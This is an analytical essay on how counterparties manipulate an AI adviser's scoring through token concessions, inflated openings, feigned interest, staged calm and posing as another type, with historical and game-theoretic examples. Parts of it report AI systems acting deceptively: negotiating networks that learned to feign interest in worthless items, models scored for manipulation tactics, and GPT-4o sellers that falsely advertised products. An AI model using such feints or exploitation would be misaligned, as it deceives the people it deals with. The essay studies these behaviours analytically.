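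*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models hiring using the same distinction. One feature makes an applicant more productive, while the other is only correlated with talent and takes almost no effort to change. When the firm publishes its rule, less talented applicants copy the second feature, so it no longer distinguishes them from talented ones. Talented applicants then have to work harder on the feature that raises productivity. Under some conditions this leaves the firm better off, even though the second feature no longer helps it identify talent.

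For A's adviser, decrees resemble the feature that is easy to game, and stopped payments resemble the one that improves through real change. But even a stopped payment is only a proxy for the permanent change A wants.

### When the counterparty is ignorant, careless or wrong about its costs

These results depend on the counterparty being very capable, which papers still commonly assume. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), for example, describes a contestant who always gives the best response to the published rule.

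*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) identifies exact knowledge of the rule as a key assumption of the field, and studies a contestant who has to estimate the rule from data. B may still prefer to stage a change when it is unsure of the rule. If it thinks staged and genuine change are equally likely to pass, staging leaves it 5 better off. Hiding the rule helps A when B suspects that the adviser checks something only real reform would deliver. If reform is certain to pass and staging passes with probability p, staging is worth 10p − 2 to B and reform is worth 3, so B stages the change only if p is above one half.

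The assumption that B responds optimally is doubtful when B is a government, because its ministries may not agree on a response or carry it out. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) list newer models in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* in which the other side responds with errors, learns as it goes or looks beyond the current round. Clumsy gaming does less damage than skilled gaming to an adviser that doesn't expect gaming, but an adviser that has prepared for skilled gaming can hurt honest countries. If the adviser subtracts 4 points from everyone, a country that never exaggerated looks 4 points worse than it is. If it raises the pass mark to 13, it turns away a deserving country with a score of 10 that didn't realise it could pass by issuing three extra decrees.

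Preparing for gaming may still be worthwhile when the model is only roughly right. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They deliberately used an imperfect estimate of the spammers' costs and tried both more and less gaming than the theory predicted. Their method classified more accurately than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming. But spammers are numerous and leave plenty of data, while A may only ever review a few dozen countries.

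B may also misjudge its own costs. If it expects staging to cost 2 but a leaked budget brings the real cost to 8, B ends up with 2, when reform would have given it 3. A has already granted access, so it still loses 6. If B instead overestimates the cost of staging at 8, it reforms, and both sides gain 3. A's protection therefore depends on what B believes staging will cost when it chooses.

The adviser also has to know something about these costs to anticipate B's response. Hardt and colleagues assume that both sides know the cost function. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops this assumption. In its model, the rule-setter doesn't know people's features or costs, and adjusts its rule over many rounds as they respond.

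The difficulty of finding a good rule also depends on the form of the costs. Hardt and colleagues can compute a nearly optimal rule efficiently when costs are "separable", as with books, where going from 50 to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that this condition seems unrealistic, because it makes moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. B's costs would not be separable if issuing a decree and withdrawing it both hurt B politically. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

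## Token concessions

A token concession requires little of the side that makes it and gives the recipient little, but an AI adviser scores it highly. To score a concession, the adviser has to compare what the other side accepts with a starting point, such as that side's opening demand, the priorities it claims to have, or the laws it had before the talks. The other side can influence all of these, so it can make a concession look larger without giving anything more.

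### Inflated openings

Suppose a firm's AI adviser is buying a machine worth 110 to the firm. The adviser opens at 60, favours meeting halfway, and reports any drop from the seller's opening price as a concession it has won. A seller who opens at 100 gets 80, but one who opens at 140 gets 100 and appears to have conceded twice as much (40 instead of 20).

| Seller's opening | Price | Apparent concession | Firm's gain |
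|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| 120 | 90 | 30 | 20 |
| 140 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| 160 | 110 | 50 | 0 |

If the seller opens at s, the final price is (60 + s)/2 and the apparent concession is (s − 60)/2. Raising the opening by one unit raises both by half a unit, so the adviser reports its best results on the machines that the firm overpays for most. A seller who wants a price p opens at 2p − 60. The only limit is the price at which the adviser would refuse to buy, and the seller can look for that price with test offers.

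Opening lower doesn't help the adviser much. If it opens at 20, a seller who opens at 140 gets only 80, but a seller who has seen the 20 can open at 180 and still get 100. As long as the adviser goes first and always splits the difference, the seller chooses the price, even if the high opening doesn't change the adviser's estimate of what the machine is worth. Language models also risk anchoring, in which the high opening does raise that estimate.

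A seller can overdo this if the buyer is willing to walk away. An early experiment with negotiating software shows how much that willingness matters. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided some books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers trained one neural network to imitate these people, but it was too willing to compromise. They trained another to win points for itself, and had it simulate how the conversation might continue before choosing each message.

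Against the imitator, the point-seeking network reached a deal 94% of the time and averaged 8.3 points to the imitator's 4.2. Against people, it reached a deal only 57% of the time and averaged 4.6 points to their 4.2. It tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked better on the imitator than on people, who often preferred no deal to giving in. Repeating a demand differs from inflating it, but an adviser that always meets halfway shares the imitator's weakness because it never penalizes the other side for bargaining hard.

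### Feigned interest

Two parties may want the same outcome on an issue without both knowing it. Suppose A and B both want B to put its customs forms online. If B realises this first, it can pretend to object, then give way in return for a longer phase-out of its subsidies. A's adviser records a concession, although B gave up nothing.

O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, studied this tactic in a laboratory simulation with human negotiators. The negotiators used it in 28% of their negotiations, and it led to good outcomes for those who did. O'Connor and Carnevale also found a passive form, in which a negotiator receives a favourable offer on the shared issue and keeps quiet about having wanted it. An adviser would find the passive form harder to catch, since the negotiator has said nothing false.

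*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) works out how far a liar can take this while still seeming fair. In its example, a man and a woman are dividing three apples and three oranges. Each piece of fruit is worth $5 to him. She wants only the apples, which are worth $10 each to her.

- If both are honest, the fair deal gives her two apples and him the other apple and all the oranges. Each gets $20.
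- If she claims to value all the fruit equally, as he does, an even split looks fair. She takes the three apples, worth $30 to her, and "gives up" the three oranges, worth $15 to him.

She is $10 better off for lying and he is $5 worse off, but he thinks he got half of everything.

The liar claimed to have the same preferences as the other negotiator. Gratch and colleagues cite a proof that this is the best possible lie when the liar knows the other side's ranking of the issues, every issue has the same number of units to divide, and both sides' preferences are simple rankings. They also compared lying with honesty for all 14,400 combinations of rankings that two people can have over five issues. The liar never did worse than an honest negotiator, and if the issues could be divided into any fraction, the liar did better in every case except where the two sides' interests really were opposed.

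Lying is harder for a negotiator who doesn't know the other side's preferences. People who share their preferences expect to hear some in return, and an early lie can backfire. Someone who dislikes apples but pretends to love them may then learn that the other side dislikes them too, and have to either take the apples or admit the lie. In a simulation by Gratch and colleagues, honesty sometimes did better than lying when the negotiator had asked only some of the questions needed to learn the other side's full ranking. A counterparty that already knows what an adviser optimises can skip this exchange of preferences.

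They then tested the lie on 75 people recruited online. Everyone imagined negotiating over fruit, read a conversation with an opponent, and considered the same final offer. Only the opponent's earlier statements differed.

| What the opponent had said | Accepted the offer | Fairness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed the same preferences | 88% | 3.73 |
| Stated its preferences honestly | 58% | 2.81 |
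| Said nothing about its preferences | 56% | 3.04 |

The study was small and nobody had anything at stake, but its result is relevant to how an adviser scores offers. The offer was worth the same to the participants in all three cases, so an adviser that counted only its principal's gain would have given the same advice each time. An adviser that scored fairness, or how much the other side gave up, would have preferred the offer from the liar.

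Software can learn this tactic without being programmed to use it. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which their networks showed interest in an item that was worthless to them and later conceded it. In the conversation they print, two hats were worth 5 points each to the network, and four books and a ball were worth nothing. The network first offered the person the ball and claimed everything else. When the person refused, it gave up the books and asked for only the hats, and the person agreed. The network scored 10 and the person 6.

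The people in the training data had mostly been honest, so a network that only imitated them was unlikely to send deceptive messages. The network could still choose a deceptive message if the simulated conversations that followed it ended with more points. Lewis and colleagues don't say how often this happened, and in the printed example the person might have accepted a plain request for both hats. The networks were also small by today's standards, so the experiment is mostly of historical interest.

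Current language models have been less prone to such feints in the one broad test that scores them. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models act as assistants with a hidden objective in 1,000 scenarios and scored the conversations for 15 kinds of manipulation. "Feint & Bait", from a group of tactics that includes lowering a user's guard through apparent concessions, averaged below 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. But each extra point was associated with a drop of about 0.12 in the simulated user's resistance, on a scale from 0 to 1, one of the steepest drops for any tactic. This is a correlation across averages, and versions of GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations. The scenarios involved giving advice rather than bargaining, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would feint if rewarded for winning negotiations.

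### Promises sold more than once

A counterparty can also make a real concession, withdraw it after the reward arrives, and offer it again. In the market-access example, B scores 1 point for issuing a decree and loses 0.2. Suppose the adviser scores each review without considering earlier ones, and B loses nothing by revoking a decree. B could issue the same decree before each of four reviews and revoke it after each one. It would earn 4 points, lose 0.8, and end up with no decree in force.

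The best-known story of token concessions concerns human lenders, so it is only an analogue for an AI adviser. Collier (2001), then head of research at the World Bank, wrote in *Consensus Building, Knowledge, and Conditionality* that Kenya sold the Bank the same agricultural reform five times in 15 years. In a 1997 work, he had put the number at four and added that Kenya reversed the reform each time after receiving the money.

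O'Brien and Ryan's study for the World Bank (1999), in *Aid and Reform in Africa*, covers the loans that Kenya received in return for economic reforms. Four of these loans came with conditions on loosening the state's control of the maize trade. The state-run National Cereals and Produce Board had a monopoly on buying maize, and the government protected it by restricting how much maize private traders could move between districts.

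| Loan | Condition on the grain trade | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1980, $55 million | Liberalise the grain market | The attempt failed |
| 1982, $131 million | Review maize marketing and carry out the recommendations | The Bank held back $50 million for nine months. Kenya then complied to the letter and later reimposed controls |
| 1986, $40 million | Restructure the grain board | Kenya did not do it |
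| 1991, $75 million | Set yearly performance contracts for the board and gradually lift the limits on moving maize | Kenya lifted a limit, restored it, resumed the reform and then cancelled it. The Bank cancelled its second payment |

Each loan had many other conditions, so these sums were not the price of the maize reform alone.

The record supports Collier's earlier count of four. World Bank agricultural projects in the 1970s had also tried and failed to loosen the maize trade, which might account for a fifth. The Bank accepted four promises about the maize trade, and Kenya kept none of them for long. The claim that Kenya reversed the reform each time after being paid is too strong. It fits the 1982 loan well, and Swamy, in another World Bank study, also records that Kenya removed the restrictions on moving maize and then reimposed them. But there was no reform to reverse under the 1980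 and 1986 loans, and in 1992 the Bank withheld part of the money. The conditions also changed from loan to loan.

The Bank had its own reasons to keep accepting token concessions. Collier points out that the agencies meant to enforce the conditions also wanted their loans repaid, and that enforcement made repayment less likely. O'Brien and Ryan think that lax enforcement in the 1980s almost certainly taught the Kenyan government that it didn't have to comply in full. Donors saw Kenya as one of Africa's better performers and did not want to punish it too hard. Something similar happened in Malawi, where Collier found the same condition in seven of the previous eight policy papers that the Bank had prepared.

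An AI adviser could develop a similar blind spot if its score includes agreements reached, even though it has no loans to recover. Each new agreement would raise the score, and admitting that the last one had failed would lower it.

### Pledges counted on announcement

If an adviser counts a promise on the day it is announced, the party making it gets credit before delivering anything. In January 2020, after a trade war, China and the United States signed the Phase One deal. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Inside U.S. Trade reports that this meant an extra $76.7 billion in 2020 and $123.3 billion in 2021. An adviser that scored trade pledges would have credited the full $200 billion immediately.

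The economist Chad Bown tallied what China actually bought. He found that the total commitment, including the 2017 level of purchases, was $502.4 billion, according to The Cattle Range's *China bought none of the $200 billion it promised from the U.S* (2022). American exports of the goods and services covered by the deal came to $288.8 billion, which Bown puts at 57% of the commitment in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022).

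That percentage makes the result look better than it was. Without the promised $200 billion increase, China would have bought $302.4 billion over two years at the 2017 rate, which is 60% of its commitment. It actually bought $13.6 billion less. An adviser that gave credit in proportion to total purchases would therefore have given China more than half credit even though its purchases fell.

Governments made larger and looser pledges in the tariff talks of 2025. In a joint statement that August, the United States and the European Union said the EU intended to buy $750 billion of American energy products through 2028, and European companies were expected to invest another $600 billion in the United States over the same period. Japan promised $550 billion of investment, and South Korea $350 billion.

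The EU's pledges are harder to check than China's. The Phase One deal set annual targets, so the shortfall was visible after a year. The European totals run through 2028, so even very low purchases by late 2026 would not yet break the pledge. The investment total also depends on companies that the EU cannot order to invest, and some of them would have built factories in the United States anyway. If an adviser credited these totals in 2025 and its principal cut tariffs before the EU delivered, the principal might wait more than three years to learn what it had received in return.

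### Sincere concessions and honest shortfalls

Small concessions are sometimes sincere, and an adviser that ignored them would miss useful evidence. Suppose A puts the chance that B is sincere at 50%, and B then abolishes one minor subsidy. If 90% of sincere partners would do this but only 30% of insincere ones, A should raise its estimate to 75%. That justifies granting access, which in the market-access example requires a chance above two in three. But if insincere partners learn that the adviser counts such gestures, 90% of them may also abolish a subsidy. A's estimate should then stay at 50%, because sincere and insincere partners are equally likely to make the gesture.

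A small first step may also be the only one a divided government can take. Kenya's 1991 plan let traders move 44 bags of maize, one lorry load, without a permit, and would then have raised the limit to 88 bags and beyond. The first limit might have been a sensible way to begin a reform that had powerful opponents, even though it looks like a token concession.

A government can also break a promise it made in good faith. O'Brien and Ryan say that some of Kenya's agreements failed because of political resistance or economic shocks that nobody had foreseen. Sometimes the lenders had made the deal with officials who wanted the reform but lacked the political support to carry it out. In a few cases, though, Kenyan officials made commitments they knew they could not meet. A record that lists only promises and failures does not distinguish between these cases.

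A party's actions when it isn't being paid help show which of its promises are sincere. Kenya took steps to free its foreign exchange market in 1991 and 1992, while its relations with donors were strained, and its trade reforms of 1993 and 1994 went further than the donors had asked. A government that made promises only to get aid would have had no reason to do this. Kenya's leaders seem to have been willing to reform trade but not maize, which makes their repeated promises on maize seem less credible than their other promises.

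The timing of a government's reversals can help test its excuse for them. When Kenya's president cancelled the maize reform in November 1992, he cited fear of a worsening drought, and the drought of 1992–93 was severe. But the grain board had already revoked the permission to move 44 bags in July 1991, only three months after a ministry announced it. The drought may explain the final cancellation, but it poorly explains the earlier one. A government would give stronger evidence of good faith by lifting its emergency controls once the emergency had passed.

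Timing is less helpful for the Phase One deal, because the commitments took effect only a month after the signing in January 2020, leaving almost no normal period in which to observe China's pace. Bown names the pandemic and the recession as unforeseen events that a deal should have been able to withstand. In an earlier report quoted by the South China Morning Post, he wrote that China was never on pace to meet its 2020 commitment and that the pandemic was "only partly to blame". China's purchases from other countries would be better evidence than timing. If China bought more of the same goods elsewhere while buying less from the United States, a general slump would not explain the shortfall. Records of orders, import licences and instructions to state-owned companies would also show whether China had tried to meet the targets.

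Gratch and colleagues suggest testing for feigned interest by offering the opposite trade. In the fruit example, the man could propose that he take all the apples and the woman all the oranges. If she valued them equally, as she claimed, she should be just as happy. But she would get nothing she wants, so she will probably refuse. A's adviser could do the same with the customs forms by offering to drop its request for online forms if B gives up the longer phase-out. If B objected to the forms as strongly as it claimed, it should be willing to consider that. One refusal proves little, since B might be holding out for a better offer, but repeated refusals of trades that B claims to find equal would be hard to explain if B were being honest.

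An inflated opening is easier to detect if the adviser can see the seller's other negotiations. A seller with high costs will open high with everyone and rarely come down far. If a seller opens at 140 only with buyers known to split the difference, and sells to others for 80, its opening reflects the buyer's rule more than the machine's cost.

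## Staged stability

Staged stability is calm or good conduct that a party keeps up because someone is measuring it, and drops when it gains by doing so. Some measures give B credit when nothing happens. In the market-access example, A's adviser counts months without a complaint, and an adviser on border security might count months without an incident.

A quiet month leaves nothing to examine, whereas a token concession at least leaves some evidence, such as a decree or a price. B often has to do little more than postpone what it would otherwise do, and it can end the quiet in a day. The month also looks the same whether B has reformed, is waiting for a better moment, or is too weak to cause trouble.

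Like small concessions, quiet months stop being evidence of sincerity once insincere partners know that the adviser treats them as evidence. If sincere partners never caused incidents and insincere ones caused one in a fifth of months, twelve quiet months would raise A's estimate of the probability that B is sincere from 50% to 94%. But if B knows that twelve quiet months win access, the estimate should stay at 50%, because an insincere B would stay quiet too.

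A party can stage calm by behaving well only on the day of measurement, or by staying quiet for years before one large breach. It can also raise so many false alarms that observers come to treat preparations for an attack as normal.

### Good conduct on the measurement date

The investment bank Lehman Brothers, which collapsed in September 2008, knew exactly when outsiders would measure it, because it published its figures at the end of each quarter. Those outsiders were human investors and rating agencies rather than an AI adviser, so the case is only an analogy. From mid-2007 they paid close attention to leverage, the ratio of a bank's assets to its own capital. Lehman could have lowered its leverage by selling property loans, but only at a large loss.

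*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), written for the bankruptcy court, describes how Lehman temporarily shrank its balance sheet at the end of a quarter. In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to take them back a few days later. This is a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet. In what it called Repo 105 transactions, Lehman handed over securities worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash, and used the larger margin to justify recording the loan as a sale. This took the securities off the balance sheet, usually for seven to ten days, and Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts. A few days into the new quarter, it borrowed money, repaid the cash with interest and took the securities back.

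| End of quarter | Moved off the balance sheet | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor wrote in a working paper that a change of 0.1 in this ratio usually counted as material. Repo 105 changed it by 1.7 to 1.9.

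The timing of these transactions reveals their purpose. Lehman had $24.2 billion in them on 15 February 2008, $49.1 billion on 29 February and $12.75 billion on 14 March. They cost more than ordinary repos, and a former financial controller told Valukas that "there was no substance to the transactions". Lehman did not follow its internal rule that the month-end amount should not exceed 120% of the daily average. Another former controller said the rule was there to ensure a legitimate business purpose, but Valukas saw no reason for the rule except to avoid attention.

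Lehman did reduce its leverage over these months. The reported ratio fell by 4.0 between November and May, and without Repo 105 it would have fallen by 3.9. The reported trend was therefore nearly right, but the level was wrong by almost two points each time, which misled anyone comparing it with a limit. Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence to support claims that Lehman had misled the public by not disclosing the transactions, but he did not decide whether they met the accounting standard.

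An adviser that reviews B on the last day of each quarter invites the same behaviour. B could stop its subsidies in the final week and resume them the week after. An average over the whole quarter or an inspection on a random date would have exposed much of Lehman's spike.

### When a reputation is worth cashing in

Averaging measurements or taking them on random dates doesn't help against a partner that behaves well every day for years and then commits one large breach, because everything the adviser observes before the breach is genuine.

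Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a party that must decide whether to trust another whose motives it doesn't know. The other party can show that it is reliable only through its actions, such as giving accurate information or performing useful services. An enemy therefore has a reason to act like a friend, because each useful act wins it more trust and a larger opportunity later. It betrays that trust once it would gain more by doing so than by keeping it. So good conduct when little is at stake is weak evidence of how the other party will behave when a lot is.

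Suppose staying quiet costs B 1 a period. The adviser relaxes after k quiet periods, and a breach in the next period brings B 12. B discounts by 0.9 a period, so a gain of 1 next period is worth 0.9 now. B's net gain from staging is:

12 × 0.9ᵏ − (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ᵏ⁻¹) = 22 × 0.9ᵏ − 10

| Quiet periods required (k) | Cost of staying quiet | Value of the breach | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
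| 3 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 5.2 | −0.5 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 3.4 | −3.8 |

All values are as B sees them at the start. Staging pays up to k = 7 and loses from k = 8.

This assumes that B knows k, that the adviser always relaxes on schedule, and that B gets nothing if it doesn't stage. It also assumes that A cannot punish the breach, and that the breach is worth 12 however long B waits. The answer changes a good deal with these assumptions:

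- If quiet costs B only 0.5 a period, A has to wait 12 periods to deter it.
- If B uses the quiet to prepare, so that the breach is worth 2 more for every period it waits, A has to wait 17.
- If A can impose a penalty of 6 after the breach, 5 periods are enough.

A can therefore relax sooner if it will still be able to punish B afterward. An adviser that looks only at how long the calm has lasted would miss both this and whether B is growing stronger.

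A wait that deters B at the start may not deter it later. If A requires eight quiet periods, B would not start staging stability. But suppose B stays quiet for three periods for some other reason, such as having a moderate government that then loses office. The adviser counts those three periods in the new government's favour, so the new government has only five left to stage, and staging them is worth 3.0 to it.

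B may also keep benefiting from A's trust. Suppose that once the adviser has relaxed, B gains a net 2 per period from access while behaving well. B can breach now for 12, or collect 2 now and breach next period, which is worth 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8. Waiting is better whenever there is a next period, so B never breaches in an open-ended relationship. This is the more hopeful side of Sobel's theory, which explains how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. If the agreement has a known final period, though, B will breach in that period.

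If A foresees that B will breach in the last period, it will withdraw access one period early. B then has a reason to breach one period before, and so on back to the start. By this reasoning, no reputation could form in a relationship with a known end. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, avoid this conclusion by adding a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs. If A thinks there is even a small chance that B is honest by nature, a dishonest B can gain by acting honestly early on. Good conduct may then last until the end is fairly near.

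A longer wait also hurts sincere partners. An honest deal in the market-access example is worth 3 to each side. Delaying the whole deal by five periods reduces its present value to 1.8 for each side, and delaying it by eight reduces it to 1.3. The effect is worse if B has to pay for its reform at the start. Access worth 10 now is worth only 6.6 to B if it comes four periods later, which is less than the reform's cost of 7. A sincere B would then refuse to reform if the wait were four periods or more, while an insincere B would still stage calm for up to seven.

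Accidents add to the delay if one incident restarts the count. Suppose a sincere partner has a one in ten chance each period of an incident it didn't want, such as a complaint from a company with a grudge. It would need about 7 periods on average to get five quiet ones in a row, and about 13 to get eight.

### The quiet before October 2023

Israel's experience with Hamas, the Palestinian group that seized control of Gaza in 2007, is a second comparable case in which the observers were human. On 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel in which the attackers killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage (Michigan Public, 2025).

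The Israeli army published a summary of its inquiry in February 2025. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reports that the army had assumed Hamas neither wanted a large war nor was preparing for one, and concluded that Hamas had systematically used deception to strengthen this belief. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) reports that after its May 2021 operation in Gaza, Israel thought it had deterred Hamas.

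According to Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*, the inquiry also found that Hamas publicly sought a ceasefire while secretly preparing to break through the army division that guarded Gaza. It had formed elite battalions by 2019 and considered itself 85% ready by the end of 2022. In the month before the attack it revived protests at the border, and the last 24 hours were completely quiet. Israeli intelligence did not flag that quiet as suspicious, and an adviser that counted incidents would have given the last day a perfect score.

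Hamas grew stronger during the calm, so the case resembles the version of the timing model in which A has to wait 17 periods instead of 8. A longer calm would have given Israel little reason to feel safer, because Hamas was using it to train.

Some of the calm was not staged. The inquiry found that Hamas had to divert resources to deal with the COVID-19 pandemic, which delayed the attack by two years, and that the delay made Israel more complacent. An observer who counted quiet months would have mistaken those two years for restraint.

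Israel also had evidence that pointed the other way. Its domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, learned of Hamas's battle plan as early as 2018 but did not consider it realistic. Israel National News reports that a review committee ruled out a lack of intelligence as a cause of the failure. Army units had collected high-quality information that could have led to a warning if analysts had handled it professionally. On this account, the calm mattered mainly because it fitted what officials already believed. An AI adviser could make the same mistake if its score counted incidents and gave no weight to captured plans or new battalions.

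Israelis also dispute who was responsible. Ynet reports that the inquiry criticised the policy of "conflict management", which aimed to preserve the status quo, and the flow of Qatari money into Gaza. The prime minister's office said that the army had not given him the findings, according to Dawn (2025). Middle East Eye quotes the opposition leader, Yair Lapid, accusing the government of "whitewashing" its own part. The army was investigating itself and released only a summary, according to PBS's *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7 and says it underestimated Hamas*. It had some reason to stress how well Hamas deceived it, although the published findings are harsh about its own intelligence officers. Outsiders cannot easily check how much of the failure was due to Hamas's deception and how much to the army's own mistakes.

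### False alarms

A state can also exploit an observer by making preparations for an attack look routine. In 1973, Egypt repeatedly called up reserves and moved forces towards the Suez Canal, then stood them down. Israel responded in the spring with an expensive mobilisation, and no attack came. When Egyptian forces gathered again in the autumn, Israeli intelligence took the build-up for an exercise until just before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

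Historians disagree about how much of this Egypt planned. The spring mobilisation may have been a feint or preparation for an attack that Egypt postponed. Israel could have drawn the wrong lesson from it either way.

An adviser that learns from the record can reach the same conclusion. Suppose it estimates the chance that a mobilisation leads to an attack, and starts at 50%, as if the record already held one attack and one false alarm. After n false alarms, its estimate is 1/(n + 2). A loses 1 by preparing, and loses 10 more from an attack if it is unprepared than if it is prepared, so it should prepare whenever the chance of attack is above 10%. After nine false alarms, A has lost 9 on needless preparation and the estimate has fallen to 1/11, or about 9%, so the adviser stops recommending that A prepare.

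The formula would be sensible for earthquakes, whose timing doesn't depend on whether anyone has prepared. But B decides which mobilisation will be real, and can attack during the first one that A ignores. If every false warning lowered the adviser's own score, it would stop recommending preparations even earlier. Mobilisations cost B money too, so its budget limits how many it can stage, as Egypt's would have.

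False alarms were probably only part of the explanation in 1973. The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that the Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry into that war, had already identified three of the failings that the army found in 2025: underestimating the enemy, missing warning signs, and being unprepared.

### Language-model sellers in a market with ratings

Online sellers face a similar choice. A seller can earn good ratings with honest sales, then cheat its last customers before leaving. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research on eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, who found that negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left. Some of these sellers may have left because their businesses were already failing, so some of the rise may not reflect deliberate cheating.

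Lei and colleagues built a simulated market to test whether language models would exploit a rating system in this way. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, traded for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each version five times. A seller could make a good product for $4 or a poor one for $2. A product sold for $8 if the seller advertised it as good and $3 if the seller advertised it as poor. An honest sale of a good product earned the seller $4, while a poor product advertised as good earned $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying, then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

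Every round, the researchers also asked each seller how it would act in five situations, without storing the questions in its memory. The answers came from a market where ratings were the only check on sellers.

| Situation described to the seller | Share choosing the exploitative answer |
|---|---|
| This is the final round and its reputation will disappear | 100% |
| It has many bad reviews and can start again under a new identity | 63.4% |
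| The market has just opened and buyers know nothing about it | 43.4% |
| It could cut its prices to build a high rating quickly | 23.2% |
| Bad ratings take time to appear | 16.2% |

The 100% doesn't establish that every seller plans to cheat at the end, although Lei and colleagues interpret it that way. They told the seller to imagine that the current round was the last and asked whether it would switch to low quality "to maximize your final profit". The seller's instructions had already made profit its sole objective, so the question nearly supplied the answer. A model can also answer one way in an interview and act differently in the market.

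The 43% for early exploitation has a similar problem. In all ten rounds, the researchers asked sellers about the opening of the market, so most answers came from sellers well past it. The question about cutting prices described something sellers couldn't do, because the market fixed the prices.

The sellers' conduct was less extreme than their answers. If all of them had switched to poor products in the last round, no good products would have been on sale, but the average number across the five runs never fell below 13 in any round. The number of poor products was highest in the first round, at about 48, and then settled at 10 to 13. The sellers' written reasoning about fake high-quality listings did turn more towards deception in rounds 8 to 10, which is some sign of an effect at the end.

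It is also unclear how often they cheated, because Lei and colleagues give two averages for falsely advertised products in the ratings-only market, 131.6 and 45.8 per run, and don't explain the difference. By the lower figure, about 13% of sales were dishonest.

Good ratings earned these sellers nothing, which is a larger problem for studying staged stability. Buyers had so much money that they bought every product, whatever the seller's record. A seller would have made the most by cheating from the first round, because selling nine poor products as good made a profit of $54, against $16 for four honestly described products. The sellers didn't know that everything would sell, and their instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers. They were more honest than they needed to be to maximize profit, but the experiment cannot show whether they would have built up a good record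 in order to exploit it later.

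## Steering an adviser that learns from the counterparty's behaviour

The earlier tricks relied on a faulty score, but an adviser that scores exactly what its principal wants can still do badly, because the best decision depends on the counterparty's situation. If B could stop its subsidies tomorrow, A's adviser should insist on that. If stopping them at once would ruin B, a slow phase-out may be the most that A can get. The adviser doesn't know which is true, so it watches how B behaves and adjusts its demands. B can then get the adviser to demand less by acting as if it were in worse trouble than it is.

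### The Stackelberg value

Strategic classification was one kind of Stackelberg game, with the adviser as the leader and B as the follower. In the general version, the leader may commit to a set of probabilities, such as inspecting one port on 60% of days and another on 40%. The follower knows the probabilities but not what the leader will do on a given day, and picks the response that is best for itself. The leader's Stackelberg value is the most it can expect from any commitment, given that the follower responds in this way:

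V = max u_L(x, j), where j is a best response to x

Here x is the leader's strategy, j is the follower's response, and u_L is the leader's average payoff. If two responses are equally good for the follower, the usual convention is that the follower picks the one the leader prefers, because the leader can normally make the follower strictly prefer that response with a tiny change in x.

To find its best strategy, the leader has to know the follower's payoffs. If it doesn't know them, it can try out strategies and learn from the follower's responses. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* that existing methods for learning this way assumed the responses were honest.

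### Posing as another type

In the main example, a defender can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher attacks one of them. Because black-market prices change during the year, the poacher is equally likely to be a specialist, who mostly wants the species in area 1, or a generalist, who values both areas equally.

| Area patrolled | Area attacked | Defender's payoff | Specialist's payoff | Generalist's payoff |
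|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against a known specialist, the defender should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. The specialist then expects 0 from either area and attacks area 1, and the defender averages 0.5. Against a known generalist, the defender does best by splitting patrols evenly, and averages 0.

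The defender can try to tell the types apart by patrolling area 1 on 60% of days for a while. An honest specialist would attack area 1 and an honest generalist area 2. But a specialist can pose as a generalist by attacking area 2, which lowers its payoff by 0.8 in each test period. The defender then splits its patrols evenly, and the specialist attacks area 1 for an average payoff of 1 instead of 0. The generalist gains nothing by posing as a specialist, so both types attack area 2 during the test and the defender can't tell them apart.

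| Defender's approach | Payoff against a specialist | Payoff against a generalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the type, if poachers are honest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Learn the type, if specialists pose as generalists | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use one plan for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use a menu designed with posing in mind | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.2475 |

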